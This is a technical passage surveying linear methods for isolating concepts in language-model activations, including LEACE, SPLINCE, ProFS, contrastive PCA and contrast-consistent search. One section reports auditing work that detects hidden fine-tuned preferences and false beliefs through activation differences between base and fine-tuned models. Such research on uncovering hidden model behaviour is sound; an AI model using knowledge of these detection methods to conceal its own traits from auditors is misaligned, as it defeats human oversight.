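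LEACE's advantage over SAL can be large when a researcher edits a model while it runs. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured their text prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better). It fitted each layer's eraser after editing the layers below, because each edit changes the states above it. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 with LEACE and to 4.69 with SAL. Both methods delete the same directions, so the gap comes from their other changes to the states. Oblique projection may not explain the whole gap, because the SAL baseline also had no bias term and therefore shifted the mean state.

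In a second experiment, *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's last-layer representations of short biographies labelled with gender and profession, then measured how well profession could still be predicted. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after the profession classifier was refitted. Profession and gender are associated in these biographies, so some of this loss may be profession signal removed along with the gender direction.

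LEACE needs many more texts than mean projection because it has to estimate C. *LEACE* fitted the language model erasers on about four million tokens. With 300 texts and 3,072 dimensions, a linear regression can usually reproduce any set of labels exactly, so s(h) returns each fitting text's own label, and LEACE becomes residualisation on those texts. On new texts, s(h) may be little more than noise. Mean projection doesn't invert C and is safer with so few texts, though it changes the states more.

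### Preserving covariance with a target

LEACE minimises the total change to the states, without regard to whether the change affects the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint that protects a chosen label. Their method, SPLINCE, requires both

PG = 0 and Pg = g, where g = Cov(h, y).

The first equation erases the content label, and the second preserves the covariance between the states and the target label. The whole vector g must stay unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that preserving only its length would be a weaker requirement.

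An orthogonal projection keeps only vectors perpendicular to those it deletes, so it can satisfy both equations only if g is perpendicular to every column of G. Content and target covariances usually aren't perpendicular, so SPLINCE needs an oblique projection that deletes every column of G and keeps g. This is impossible if g lies in the span of G, because P would have to both delete and keep g. Otherwise, SPLINCE chooses the permitted map that changes the states least. With two groups, it moves each state along the same δ as LEACE, but by an amount s(h) that has zero covariance with the target.

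A method can preserve covariance with the target and still make the target harder to read. Suppose the topic z and the emotion y each equal ±1 and agree in 80% of texts. The states are h = 3zu + yw + noise, where u and w are perpendicular and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in each of two dimensions. Because topic and emotion are correlated, the difference between the topic means points along 3u + 0.6w, which includes part of the emotion direction. Deleting this direction leaves one dimension, proportional to y − 0.6z plus noise. The covariance between the emotion label and the coordinate along w was 1 before the deletion. It falls to about 0.6 with mean projection or LEACE and stays at 1 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE preserves it by stretching the remaining dimension, which stretches the noise equally. The best threshold therefore identifies the emotion in 87% of texts with all three methods,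 compared with more than 99% for the coordinate along w in the original states.

This illustrates a theorem of Holstege and colleagues about when the choice of projection stops mattering. Suppose P₁ and P₂ delete exactly the same subspace. The difference h − P₂h lies in that subspace, so P₁ deletes it, and P₁h = P₁P₂h. Any linear score on the first set of states can then be rewritten as a linear score on the second:

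vᵀP₁h = (P₁ᵀv)ᵀP₂h.

If a researcher erases content just before the last layer and then refits that layer as a linear classifier with no penalty on its weights, every projection that deletes the same subspace leads to the same predictions. In this case, SAL with all its directions, LEACE and SPLINCE all give the same predictions.

The choice of projection still matters for a penalised classifier, because the same score may require larger weights after one projection than after another. It also matters for nearest-neighbour rules and silhouette scores, and when the later layers stay fixed, as when someone edits the middle of a language model. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on Bias in Bios, the biographies dataset described above, and on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. Where they refitted the last layer, the theorem implies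 that any gain over LEACE came from the weight penalty or from incomplete fitting.

### Erasing content to reveal a target

Hiding an attribute such as gender requires removing every usable trace of it, but revealing a target such as emotion only requires removing enough topic information that it no longer overwhelms the target. Deleting a few strong topic directions may therefore work better than deleting them all. Linear erasure guarantees that the content label is removed, but not that the target is preserved, so a researcher who wants to reveal a target must also keep it out of the estimate of content.

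He and colleagues show how the target gets in. For a binary content label and a binary target, the covariance that global erasure removes is

Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of texts with y = 1. For each target class, c is the covariance between state and content label within the class, ρ is the share of its texts with z = 1, and m is its mean state. The last term points along the difference between the target classes' mean states, m₁ − m₀, and is zero when both classes have the same mix of topics. When the mix differs, erasing the content label also removes target signal.

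They also prove that, whenever the two labels are associated, no set of states can satisfy all of the following:

- linear erasure of the content label over all texts;
- linear erasure of the content label within each target class;
- a difference between the mean states of the target classes.

In the emotion example, the remaining dimension satisfies the first and third conditions, so it must fail the second. Along that dimension, texts with the usual pairing of topic and emotion average ±0.39, while those with the unusual pairing average ±1.57. Topic is therefore readable again among texts with the same emotion. The two emotions are also closer together in the usual pairings, which make up 80% of the sample. SPLINCE cannot avoid this, because it also enforces erasure over all texts.

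Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), drops the requirement of erasure over all texts. It estimates c₀ and c₁ separately and applies LEACE to the subspace they span, which has at most two dimensions for two binary labels. Fitting requires both labels for every text, but the resulting map can be applied to new states without labels. In the emotion example, both c₀ and c₁ point along u, so TC-LEACE removes only the coordinate along u and leaves the one along w. Topic can still be predicted from the cleaned states to the extent that emotion predicts it. This may be a defect in a privacy application, but a researcher who wants to read emotion has no reason to remove the remaining topic information.

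He and colleagues tested the method on image embeddings, the vectors that vision models compute for pictures. In one dataset of 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung after erasing information about chest tubes, a common treatment for it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear accuracy on the diagnosis that LEACE had lost, and left about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis group as LEACE did. On pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the gains were mostly in pairs that were strongly associated. The algebra also applies to hidden states of language models, but these experiments do not show how large the gain would be there.

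Residualisation can follow the same principle if the researcher regresses the states on topic and emotion together and subtracts only the part attributed to topic. A simpler remedy is to balance the texts before fitting, so that every topic has the same share of each emotion, as in Anthropic's emotion stories. Balancing removes the last term of the formula, but c₀ and c₁ may still point in different directions, and deleting their average then leaves some topic signal within each emotion.

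None of these corrections protects a target whose direction overlaps with content inside each target class. The researcher therefore has to measure how well the same probe predicts the target before and after the deletion, on topics that were used to fit neither the eraser nor the probe. Held-out topics are especially important for TC-LEACE, because its eraser is fitted using the target labels.

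## Subtracting matched pairs

Unlike the erasure methods above, paired differencing doesn't need an estimate of the content directions. It takes two inputs that share their content and subtracts one hidden state from the other, so the shared part cancels regardless of its direction. Choosing the inputs is hard because any unintended difference between them also stays in the result.

### What cancels and what stays

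Suppose that pair i consists of a text with the target property and a matched text without it, and that their hidden states are

h⁺ᵢ = cᵢ + s⁺ + e⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ = cᵢ + s⁻ + e⁻ᵢ.

The vector cᵢ is the content that the two texts share, s⁺ and s⁻ are what the target contributes, and e⁺ᵢ and e⁻ᵢ are everything else. The difference is

dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ = (s⁺ − s⁻) + (e⁺ᵢ − e⁻ᵢ).

In the first worked example, subtracting matched states removes the content, however large it was, and leaves 2w plus noise. With 1,000 dimensions, the noise has a squared length of 80, compared with 4 for 2w, so a single difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.22 with w. Averaging over N pairs divides the noise's squared length by N, and 100 pairs raise the cosine similarity to about 0.91.

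For equally weighted matched pairs, this average equals the difference of means, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*:

δ = (1/N) Σ dᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The right-hand side contains no trace of the pairing, so matching affects only what goes into the two means. With 100 angry and 100 calm texts on unrelated subjects, chance differences in content would add an error along u with a standard deviation of 1.4, while the target has length 2. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 20,000 texts in each group. Matched pairs remove it entirely. (As in the two-topic example above, the difference of means generally isn't the direction a probe would learn.)

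Subtracting matched pairs removes shared content only from the estimate of the direction δ. A new text usually has no matched partner to subtract, so projecting its activations onto δ can bring back the cross-talk described earlier.

Averaging over N matched pairs shrinks the differences that vary by chance from pair to pair by a factor of √N. It does not shrink systematic differences, such as the greater average length of the angry versions, because their mean is not zero.

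Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a difference. They built steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the mean over all classes from the mean of the target class. With a natural mix of topics, the vectors scored 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 2 combining concept expression, fluency and instruction-following. When about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic groups, the score fell to 0.306, and the vectors' cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic direction, which required topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. Subtraction and labelled erasure can therefore work together if the researcher knows which confound to label.

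Some systematic differences are harder to anticipate. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that contrasts successes with failures on a task with two labels. If the failures fall mostly on one label, the vector captures a preference for the other label instead of better reasoning. Balancing the labels within both the successes and the failures would cancel that preference.

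The choice of comparison sentence also changes what the subtraction isolates. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish between comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" and comparing it with "This film lasts two hours". The first two sentences both pass judgement, so subtracting one from the other cancels whatever judgements have in common. Subtracting the neutral sentence instead leaves that common part in δ, along with the positive sentiment.

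Templates are the simplest way to hold everything but the target concept constant. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept in sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word. Longer responses are harder to match because, as *AmbiSteer* (2026) points out, two free responses may differ in length and wording as well as in the intended strategy. One remedy is to present both responses as options in the same multiple-choice prompt, so that the paired inputs differ only in the final answer letter. However, a direction taken from multiple-choice answers may not work as well on ordinary prose.

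### Reading a difference through the vocabulary

The methods so far average many differences. Tuomi's contrastive projection can work with a single pair, because it turns the difference into words. It extends the logit lens, an established technique that multiplies one hidden state by the model's output matrix W_U, to a difference of two:

W_U(h₁ − h₂) = W_U h₁ − W_U h₂.

Subtraction cancels the scores of tokens that both states promote equally. The highest resulting scores belong to tokens that the first state promotes more, and the lowest to those that the second promotes more.

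In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the ordinary logit lens gives much the same function words, such as "not", "more" and "made", for "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting the second prompt's state from the first's gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onward. Reversing the subtraction gives words about animals, including "grooming" and "breeds".

A legible result depends on the pair. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because a token's position also affects its state. Tuomi adds three rules:

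- **Put shared text before the change.** In Phi-2 the first token has a norm of 941 at layer 8, about twenty times that of other tokens, so a difference there swamps the rest. Writing "the" instead of "The" in only the second hot-dog prompt moved the best food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12, where rank 0 is the top. Starting both prompts with "My grandmother said that" moved it to rank 0.
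- **Match the token at which the states are read.** Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture, in sentences ending in "boring" or "dull". When the last words matched, the difference gave "literary" and "lectures". When one sentence ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", the difference was up to ten times longer at layer 1, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" hid the context until the last few layers.
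- **Match the token that the model is about to predict.** After both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is". The difference at "Japan" therefore shows the stored relation, with words about places on one side and money on the other. One token later the predictions diverge, and the difference shows answers such as "Tokyo" and "yen".

The rules make a pair easier to read, but changing one word can still change several properties. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, for being a pet and for temperature, each from averages over many nouns. At layer 20 the hot-dog difference had coordinates of +21, −20 and +15 along them. He then moved the cold-dog state along these directions and measured food words' share of the total probability of food and animal words. Moving it along edibility alone raised this share from 0 to 0.03, and along petness alone to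 0.01, but moving it along both raised the share to 0.98. Temperature had no effect, so a sizeable part of the difference was irrelevant to the prediction that the pair was meant to explain.

To isolate one property, Tuomi averages several contrasts that share it but differ otherwise. From the state for "hot dog", he subtracted the states for cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs, one at a time. Anger and age tend to average out, leaving the contrast between food and animal. The word "hot" is also present in all five contrasts, so averaging cannot remove its own contribution. The five differences had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.84 with each other at the word "dog", which Tuomi takes as evidence of a stable food direction. This agreement is less striking than it looks, because all five differences contain the same hot-dog state. Their cosines would be about 0.5 even if the six states were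 unrelated vectors of equal length.

### When the words are unreadable

Tuomi repeated the hot-dog experiment in two other models. All three models showed food words at "was", where they predict the next token, but they differed at "dog". He also trained a linear probe to separate foods, such as steak, from animals, such as poodles, and applied it to the states at "dog".

| Model | First layer with food words at "was" | Best food rank at "dog", one pair | Best food rank at "dog", five pairs averaged | Probe's probability of food for "hot dog" |
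|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14 | 17 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 |

The probe gave "cold dog" a probability near zero in every model, so the distinction was present at "dog" in Qwen even though the difference produced no clear food word there. An unreadable difference is only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property can lie along directions that match no particular token.

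A readable word can also be weak evidence of presence. A vocabulary of V tokens offers so many directions that even a random vector will align with one of them to some extent. Tuomi estimates the largest squared cosine to expect by chance as

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V)),

which is 0.89% for Phi-2. "Delicious" reached 1.9% at "was" by layer 24. "Fried" topped the list at "dog" but reached only 0.6%. It could still come first because the logit lens also rewards tokens whose output vectors are long.

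The top words depend on the network. In five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten words for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words. But in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the difference favoured words chosen in advance for the concept over their opposites. That test is more convincing than the lists of words, which Tuomi selected from several hundred readings and judged by eye.

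### ProFS: from differences to a subspace

Averaging works well only when the target adds roughly the same vector to every pair. Some targets add different vectors to different pairs, and these need a subspace. Tuomi compared literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy". The directions for "cold" and "heavy", whose metaphors both concern mood, had a cosine similarity of 0.58, but the direction for "bright" had a similarity of at most 0.14 with any of the others. An equal-weight average of the four would have a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the direction for "bright".

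Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, extract one with a method called ProFS (projection filter for subspaces). Their aim is to remove toxic language from a model, so here the target signal is what they eventually delete. They assume that the embeddings of a toxic sentence and its non-toxic partner have the form

x⁺ᵢ = a⁺ᵢμ + Bfᵢ + B̃f̃ᵢ + u⁺ᵢ and x⁻ᵢ = a⁻ᵢμ + B̃f̃ᵢ + u⁻ᵢ.

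The vector μ represents common words and is part of every sentence in varying amounts. The columns of B span the toxic subspace and the columns of B̃ span the context subspace, while fᵢ and f̃ᵢ give the amounts of each for pair i. The last terms are noise. Subtraction cancels the context B̃f̃ᵢ but leaves (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)μ, because the two sentences may contain different amounts of common words. Uppaal and colleagues estimate μ as the mean of the non-toxic embeddings and project it out of every difference.

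The method then stacks the N differences as the rows of a matrix T and computes its singular value decomposition. The top k right singular vectors, which are the leading eigenvectors of TᵀT = Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ, define the toxic subspace. With no noise and enough varied pairs, these vectors span exactly the part of B that remains after removing μ. With noise, the error is at most proportional to the size of the noise divided by the kth singular value of the signal. The last step replaces certain weight matrices W in the upper layers with (I − V_kV_kᵀ)W, where the columns of V_k are the top k vectors, so those matrices can no longer write to the toxic subspace.

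This decomposition tolerates wrong labels because swapping a pair's labels changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, which leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged. In GPT-2, ProFS worked almost as well when half the pairs had the wrong label, whereas a difference of means would have shrunk to about zero.

The same property makes ProFS vulnerable to content that averaging would remove. Suppose each difference is 2w + xᵢv, where v is a leftover content direction and xᵢ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 3. The average of 100 differences is 2w plus an error of about 0.3 along v. But the singular value decomposition ranks directions by their average squared component, which is 9 along v and 4 along w, so v comes first. Real differences contain such content. In GPT-2, the first two singular vectors matched toxic words, but the third matched words such as "disclaimer" and the fourth "globalization" and "empire". Uppaal and colleagues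 used two vectors for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models, and they warn that a poor selection can badly damage a model.

They compared ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the non-toxic member of each pair. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO (2,000 pairs) | After ProFS (500 pairs) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after ProFS |
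|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models with a quarter of the data. In GPT-2, 50 pairs were enough to reduce toxicity greatly. Removing μ first was essential in this model. Without that step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, because the edit also deleted the direction for common words.

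These results show that the subspace matters for toxic output and contains little that the models need for ordinary text. They are weaker evidence that it contains only toxicity. The non-toxic sentences came from Wikipedia and their toxic partners came from a text generator, so the subspace could also contain any consistent difference between encyclopaedia prose and generated text.

### One text, two models

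A researcher can also keep exactly the same text and change the model. They run the text through a base model and a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and subtract the activations to get h_ft − h_base. The subtraction makes sense only if fine-tuning has left most directions with the same meaning in both models.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) averaged this difference over 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, separately for each of the first five token positions, at the middle layer. Changes that depend on the particular text average out, and any constant shift remains. This systematic part of the difference was a problem earlier, but here it is what the researcher wants. Minder and colleagues read the shift by converting it into tokens and by adding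 it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned harmful advice, a hidden preference for cats, or a word-guessing game. An AI agent tried to identify the subject of each model's training, and a second model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

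| What the agent could use | Broad topic identified (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to the models, no differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also found the traces with a less exact comparison, in which they subtracted the activations of the original model, before its chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training too, but the agent did about equally well on the false-fact models they tested.

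They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned state's coordinate along the average difference δ with the base model's coordinate:

h̃ = h_ft − δ δᵀ(h_ft − h_base)/(δᵀδ).

This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The Gemma model got slightly worse at this, but replacing its coordinates along unrelated directions had a similar effect, probably because fine-tuning had changed its states more broadly.

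Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One ordinary document for every ten specialised ones was enough to weaken them substantially, and with equal numbers the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In the smallest Llama model, mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, and they caution that narrowly trained models may not realistically represent models with more varied training. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well differencing would find a subtle change in a commercial model.

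Subtracting the models' outputs may be more sensitive than subtracting their activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' scores for every possible next token and found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried. Any such comparison also needs a control. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers and found that some apparent detections of hidden behaviour also appeared in the controls.

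### Contrastive and sparse-autoencoder directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set. It finds these directions without pairs or labels. The post *Finding features in Transformers* reports preliminary evidence that models respond more strongly to contrastive directions than to autoencoder directions. Each contrastive direction was the difference between the means of two classes, such as English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female, with 30 matched prompts per class. The experiment pushed states at an early layer along each direction and measured how far the states near the end of the model moved. In three models, small pushes along the contrastive directions had a large effect, while autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones.

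The comparison covers only three contrasts, all obvious, and the result may depend on which autoencoder directions are tested. The main experiment used the directions most active on each prompt. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that choosing directions by their effect on the output made autoencoder steering two to three times as effective, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that a direction's effect varied with the autoencoder's sparsity. A strong response also doesn't prove that a direction is clean, since a model may respond just as strongly to other content left in a difference of means.

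## Comparing two covariance matrices

ProFS ranks directions by how much matched pairs differ along them, so content left over after the subtraction can outrank the target. The methods below also measure each direction's variance in data where only the content varies, and look for directions with high target variance and low content variance. Most need two sets of texts with similar content, but not matched pairs.

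### Contrastive PCA

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, proposed the simplest version. Let C_T be the covariance matrix of hidden states on target texts, in which the target signal and the content both vary. Let C_B be the covariance matrix on background texts, in which only the content varies. Contrastive PCA finds the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_T v − α vᵀC_B v = vᵀ(C_T − αC_B)v,

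where α ≥ 0 sets the penalty on background variance. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint vᵀv = 1 and setting the gradient to zero gives

(C_T − αC_B)v = λv.

The solutions are therefore eigenvectors of C_T − αC_B. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that the objective equals λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The next eigenvectors give further directions, as in ordinary PCA.

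With α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target texts. As α grows without limit, the method deletes every direction along which the background varies and applies PCA to the rest. Anthropic's neutral-text step resembles this extreme, except that it deletes only the top K background directions. Intermediate values penalize each direction in proportion to its background variance. Abid and colleagues prove that, as α varies, the top component passes through every direction for which no other direction has both more target variance and less background variance. The theorem doesn't identify the right α. Their software tries 40 values, groups those that give similar subspaces, and shows the user one result from each group.

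In one demonstration, the target data were 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of grass. The first two principal components reflected the grass. With other photographs of grass as the background data and α = 2, the 0s and 1s formed separate clusters. Photographs of bikes or sky worked about as well, so the background data do not have to match the unwanted content exactly.

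### A two-dimensional example

Take the first worked example again, h = a·u + b·w + noise, but in two dimensions and with a dot product of 0.3 between u and w. The background texts have the same content and noise, but b is always zero. Then

C_T = 100uuᵀ + wwᵀ + 0.04I and C_B = 100uuᵀ + 0.04I.

The table shows the results of reading the target's sign along the direction each method finds. The last row uses the ratio of the two variances instead of their difference.

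| Method | Direction found | Size of target in the reading | Standard deviation of content in the reading | Sign correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (α = 0) | Almost exactly u | 0.30 | 10 | 51% |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1 | w | 1 | 3 | 63% |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 2 | Almost perpendicular to u | 0.95 | 0.03 | Over 99% |
| Ratio of variances | Almost perpendicular to u | 0.95 | 0.001 | Over 99% |

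PCA finds the content direction. With α = 1, the content cancels and C_T − C_B = wwᵀ, so the method recovers exactly w, the direction in which the target changes the state. Reading along w brings back the cross-talk described earlier. With α = 2, the subtraction more than cancels the content and so penalizes directions that contain it, which tilts the top component until it is almost perpendicular to u.

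Setting α = 1 is also unreliable when there are few texts. A variance estimated from N normally distributed values has a relative standard error of about √(2/N), which is 10% for 200 texts. If the background texts understate the content variance by 10%, C_T − C_B becomes 10uuᵀ + wwᵀ and the top component is the content again. With α = 2, the same error does not cause this. Very large values of α can make contrastive PCA select noise. If the states had a third coordinate containing only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, contrastive PCA would pick that coordinate once α exceeded about 31, because its variance is so small.

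de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, found the same problem in larger simulations. They doubled the variance of two weak dimensions in one dataset and left many stronger dimensions alone. With 100,000 samples, subtracting the covariance matrices identified the two dimensions. With 1,000 samples, the errors in the stronger dimensions were larger than the signal, and only some values of α gave the right answer. In one simulation, 2.6 worked but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

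Choosing α by how clearly the results form clusters is also unsafe. De Oliveira and colleagues used photographs of happy and angry faces as the target data and neutral photographs of the same people as the background. At α = 0.2, the faces formed two clean clusters, but these reflected skin colour. At α = 1.7, the clusters were less distinct but reflected the expressions, and the labels were needed to tell which result was correct.

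### The ratio form

The ratio form maximises vᵀC_T v / vᵀC_B v. The length of v does not affect the ratio, so one can fix vᵀC_B v = 1 and maximise the numerator. The Lagrange condition is then

C_T v = λC_B v,

a generalised eigenvalue problem in which λ is the ratio itself. Rearranging it as (C_T − λC_B)v = 0 shows the connection with contrastive PCA. The best direction for the ratio is the top component of contrastive PCA when α equals the largest λ, so the ratio form in effect chooses α by itself. In the example, it chooses about 24.

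de Oliveira and colleagues also recommend a symmetric version, which divides vᵀ(C_T − C_B)v by vᵀ(C_T + C_B)v and gives scores between −1 and 1. They presented their methods as new and unsupervised. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, showed that all of them solve the general problem Av = λBv with different choices of A and B. In their published response, *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"* (2025), de Oliveira and Sjulson accepted the equivalence. Woller and colleagues also argue that the methods are supervised, because a researcher who sorts data into two sets has in effect labelled them. For hidden states this is a useful warning. Any difference between the two sets of texts, such as more varied sentence lengths in the target set, counts as target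 variance.

The ratio form fails when there are fewer texts than dimensions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 200 background texts vary along at most 199 independent directions, so the estimated background variance is zero along at least 2,873 others. If the target texts vary along one of these, the ratio is infinite. De Oliveira and colleagues exclude dimensions without variance in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but doesn't supply the missing data. With 200 texts in each set, the symmetric version typically has 199 independent directions tied at the maximum score of 1, because the target texts vary along them and the background texts do not.

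The usual remedy is to regularise by replacing C_B with C_B + γI, so that every direction has a background variance of at least γ. The value of γ matters as much as α did. When γ is much larger than the background variances, the denominator is nearly the same in every direction and the method behaves like PCA. In the two-dimensional example, the content returns at a γ of about 0.9. Another option is to reduce the states to fewer dimensions than there are texts, but using PCA for this can discard a weak target before the comparison starts.

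### The labelled case

When the target texts have target labels, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can use them directly. Let p_k be the share of texts in class k, with mean μ_k and covariance C_k, and let μ be the overall mean. LDA maximises vᵀS_b v / vᵀS_w v, where

S_b = Σ p_k(μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ and S_w = Σ p_k C_k.

S_b measures variation between classes and S_w measures variation within them. With two classes, S_b is a multiple of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. The product S_b v therefore always points along δ, and the equation S_b v = λS_w v gives

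v ∝ S_w⁻¹δ.

In the example, S_w equals C_B and δ equals 2w, so LDA finds the same direction as the ratio form. The background texts supplied the within-class covariance that LDA would have calculated from the labels. LDA has the same weakness when texts are few, because it inverts S_w. LDA reduces the weight on content directions in proportion to their variance, whereas orthogonal projection deletes them.

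Xenos and colleagues use labels with the difference form, which requires no inverse. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, starts with several classes of text, one for each concept. For class c, let S_c be the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ, where μ_G is the mean of the class means. To build a steering vector for class t, they take the top k eigenvectors of

S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes),

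where r plays the role of α. They then project μ_t − μ_G onto the span of those eigenvectors.

In the test described earlier, which used a deliberately skewed mix of topics, this projection raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543 without using topic labels. Deleting the labelled topic direction gave only a slightly higher score. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction fell to 0.071. The method could suppress topic because the texts for the other concepts also varied in topic, which gave the topic direction a large penalty. A confound present only in the target class would get no such penalty.

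On ordinary data, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark when Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, and in 10 when they fixed k = 32 and r = 1. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards varied concepts, the projection accounted for 0.17 to 0.19 points. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 0.78 for the tuned method. Xenos and colleagues caution that estimates of S_c can become unreliable with very few examples.

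### Contrast-consistent search

Sometimes a researcher has no trustworthy target labels, for example when the question is whether a model represents a statement as true and people do not know the answer themselves. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find such a direction from logical consistency alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each question with "Yes" and with "No", which gives a matched pair of states h⁺ and h⁻. It normalises all the "Yes" states together and all the "No" states together, to remove the difference between the two words. It then trains a probe p(h) = σ(θᵀh + c) to minimise the average of

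[p(h⁺) + p(h⁻) − 1]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The combined loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to decide that afterwards.

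Properties other than truth can also satisfy both terms. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to each prompt. The CCS probes then classified the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on the intended question fell to about 50%.

This is surprising, because both members of a pair contain the same added word, which should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the word changes how the model represents the answer. In simplified form, the difference for a pair with word j is

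h⁺ − h⁻ = f + Δⱼ ± t,

where f is the usual difference between the two answers, ±t depends on which answer is true, and Δⱼ is the change that word j makes to the difference. If each word appears in half the pairs, normalising over the whole dataset subtracts f + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂) and leaves

±t ± ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂).

Both remaining terms take one of two opposite values, as the CCS loss requires, so the probe tends to learn the longer one. Their analysis of variance shows why. If x and y are the coordinates of h⁺ and h⁻ along some direction, both with mean zero, then

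Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy].

The first two terms are large when the coordinates lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term is large when x and y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. CCS therefore favours directions along which the differences have high variance, much as ProFS does.

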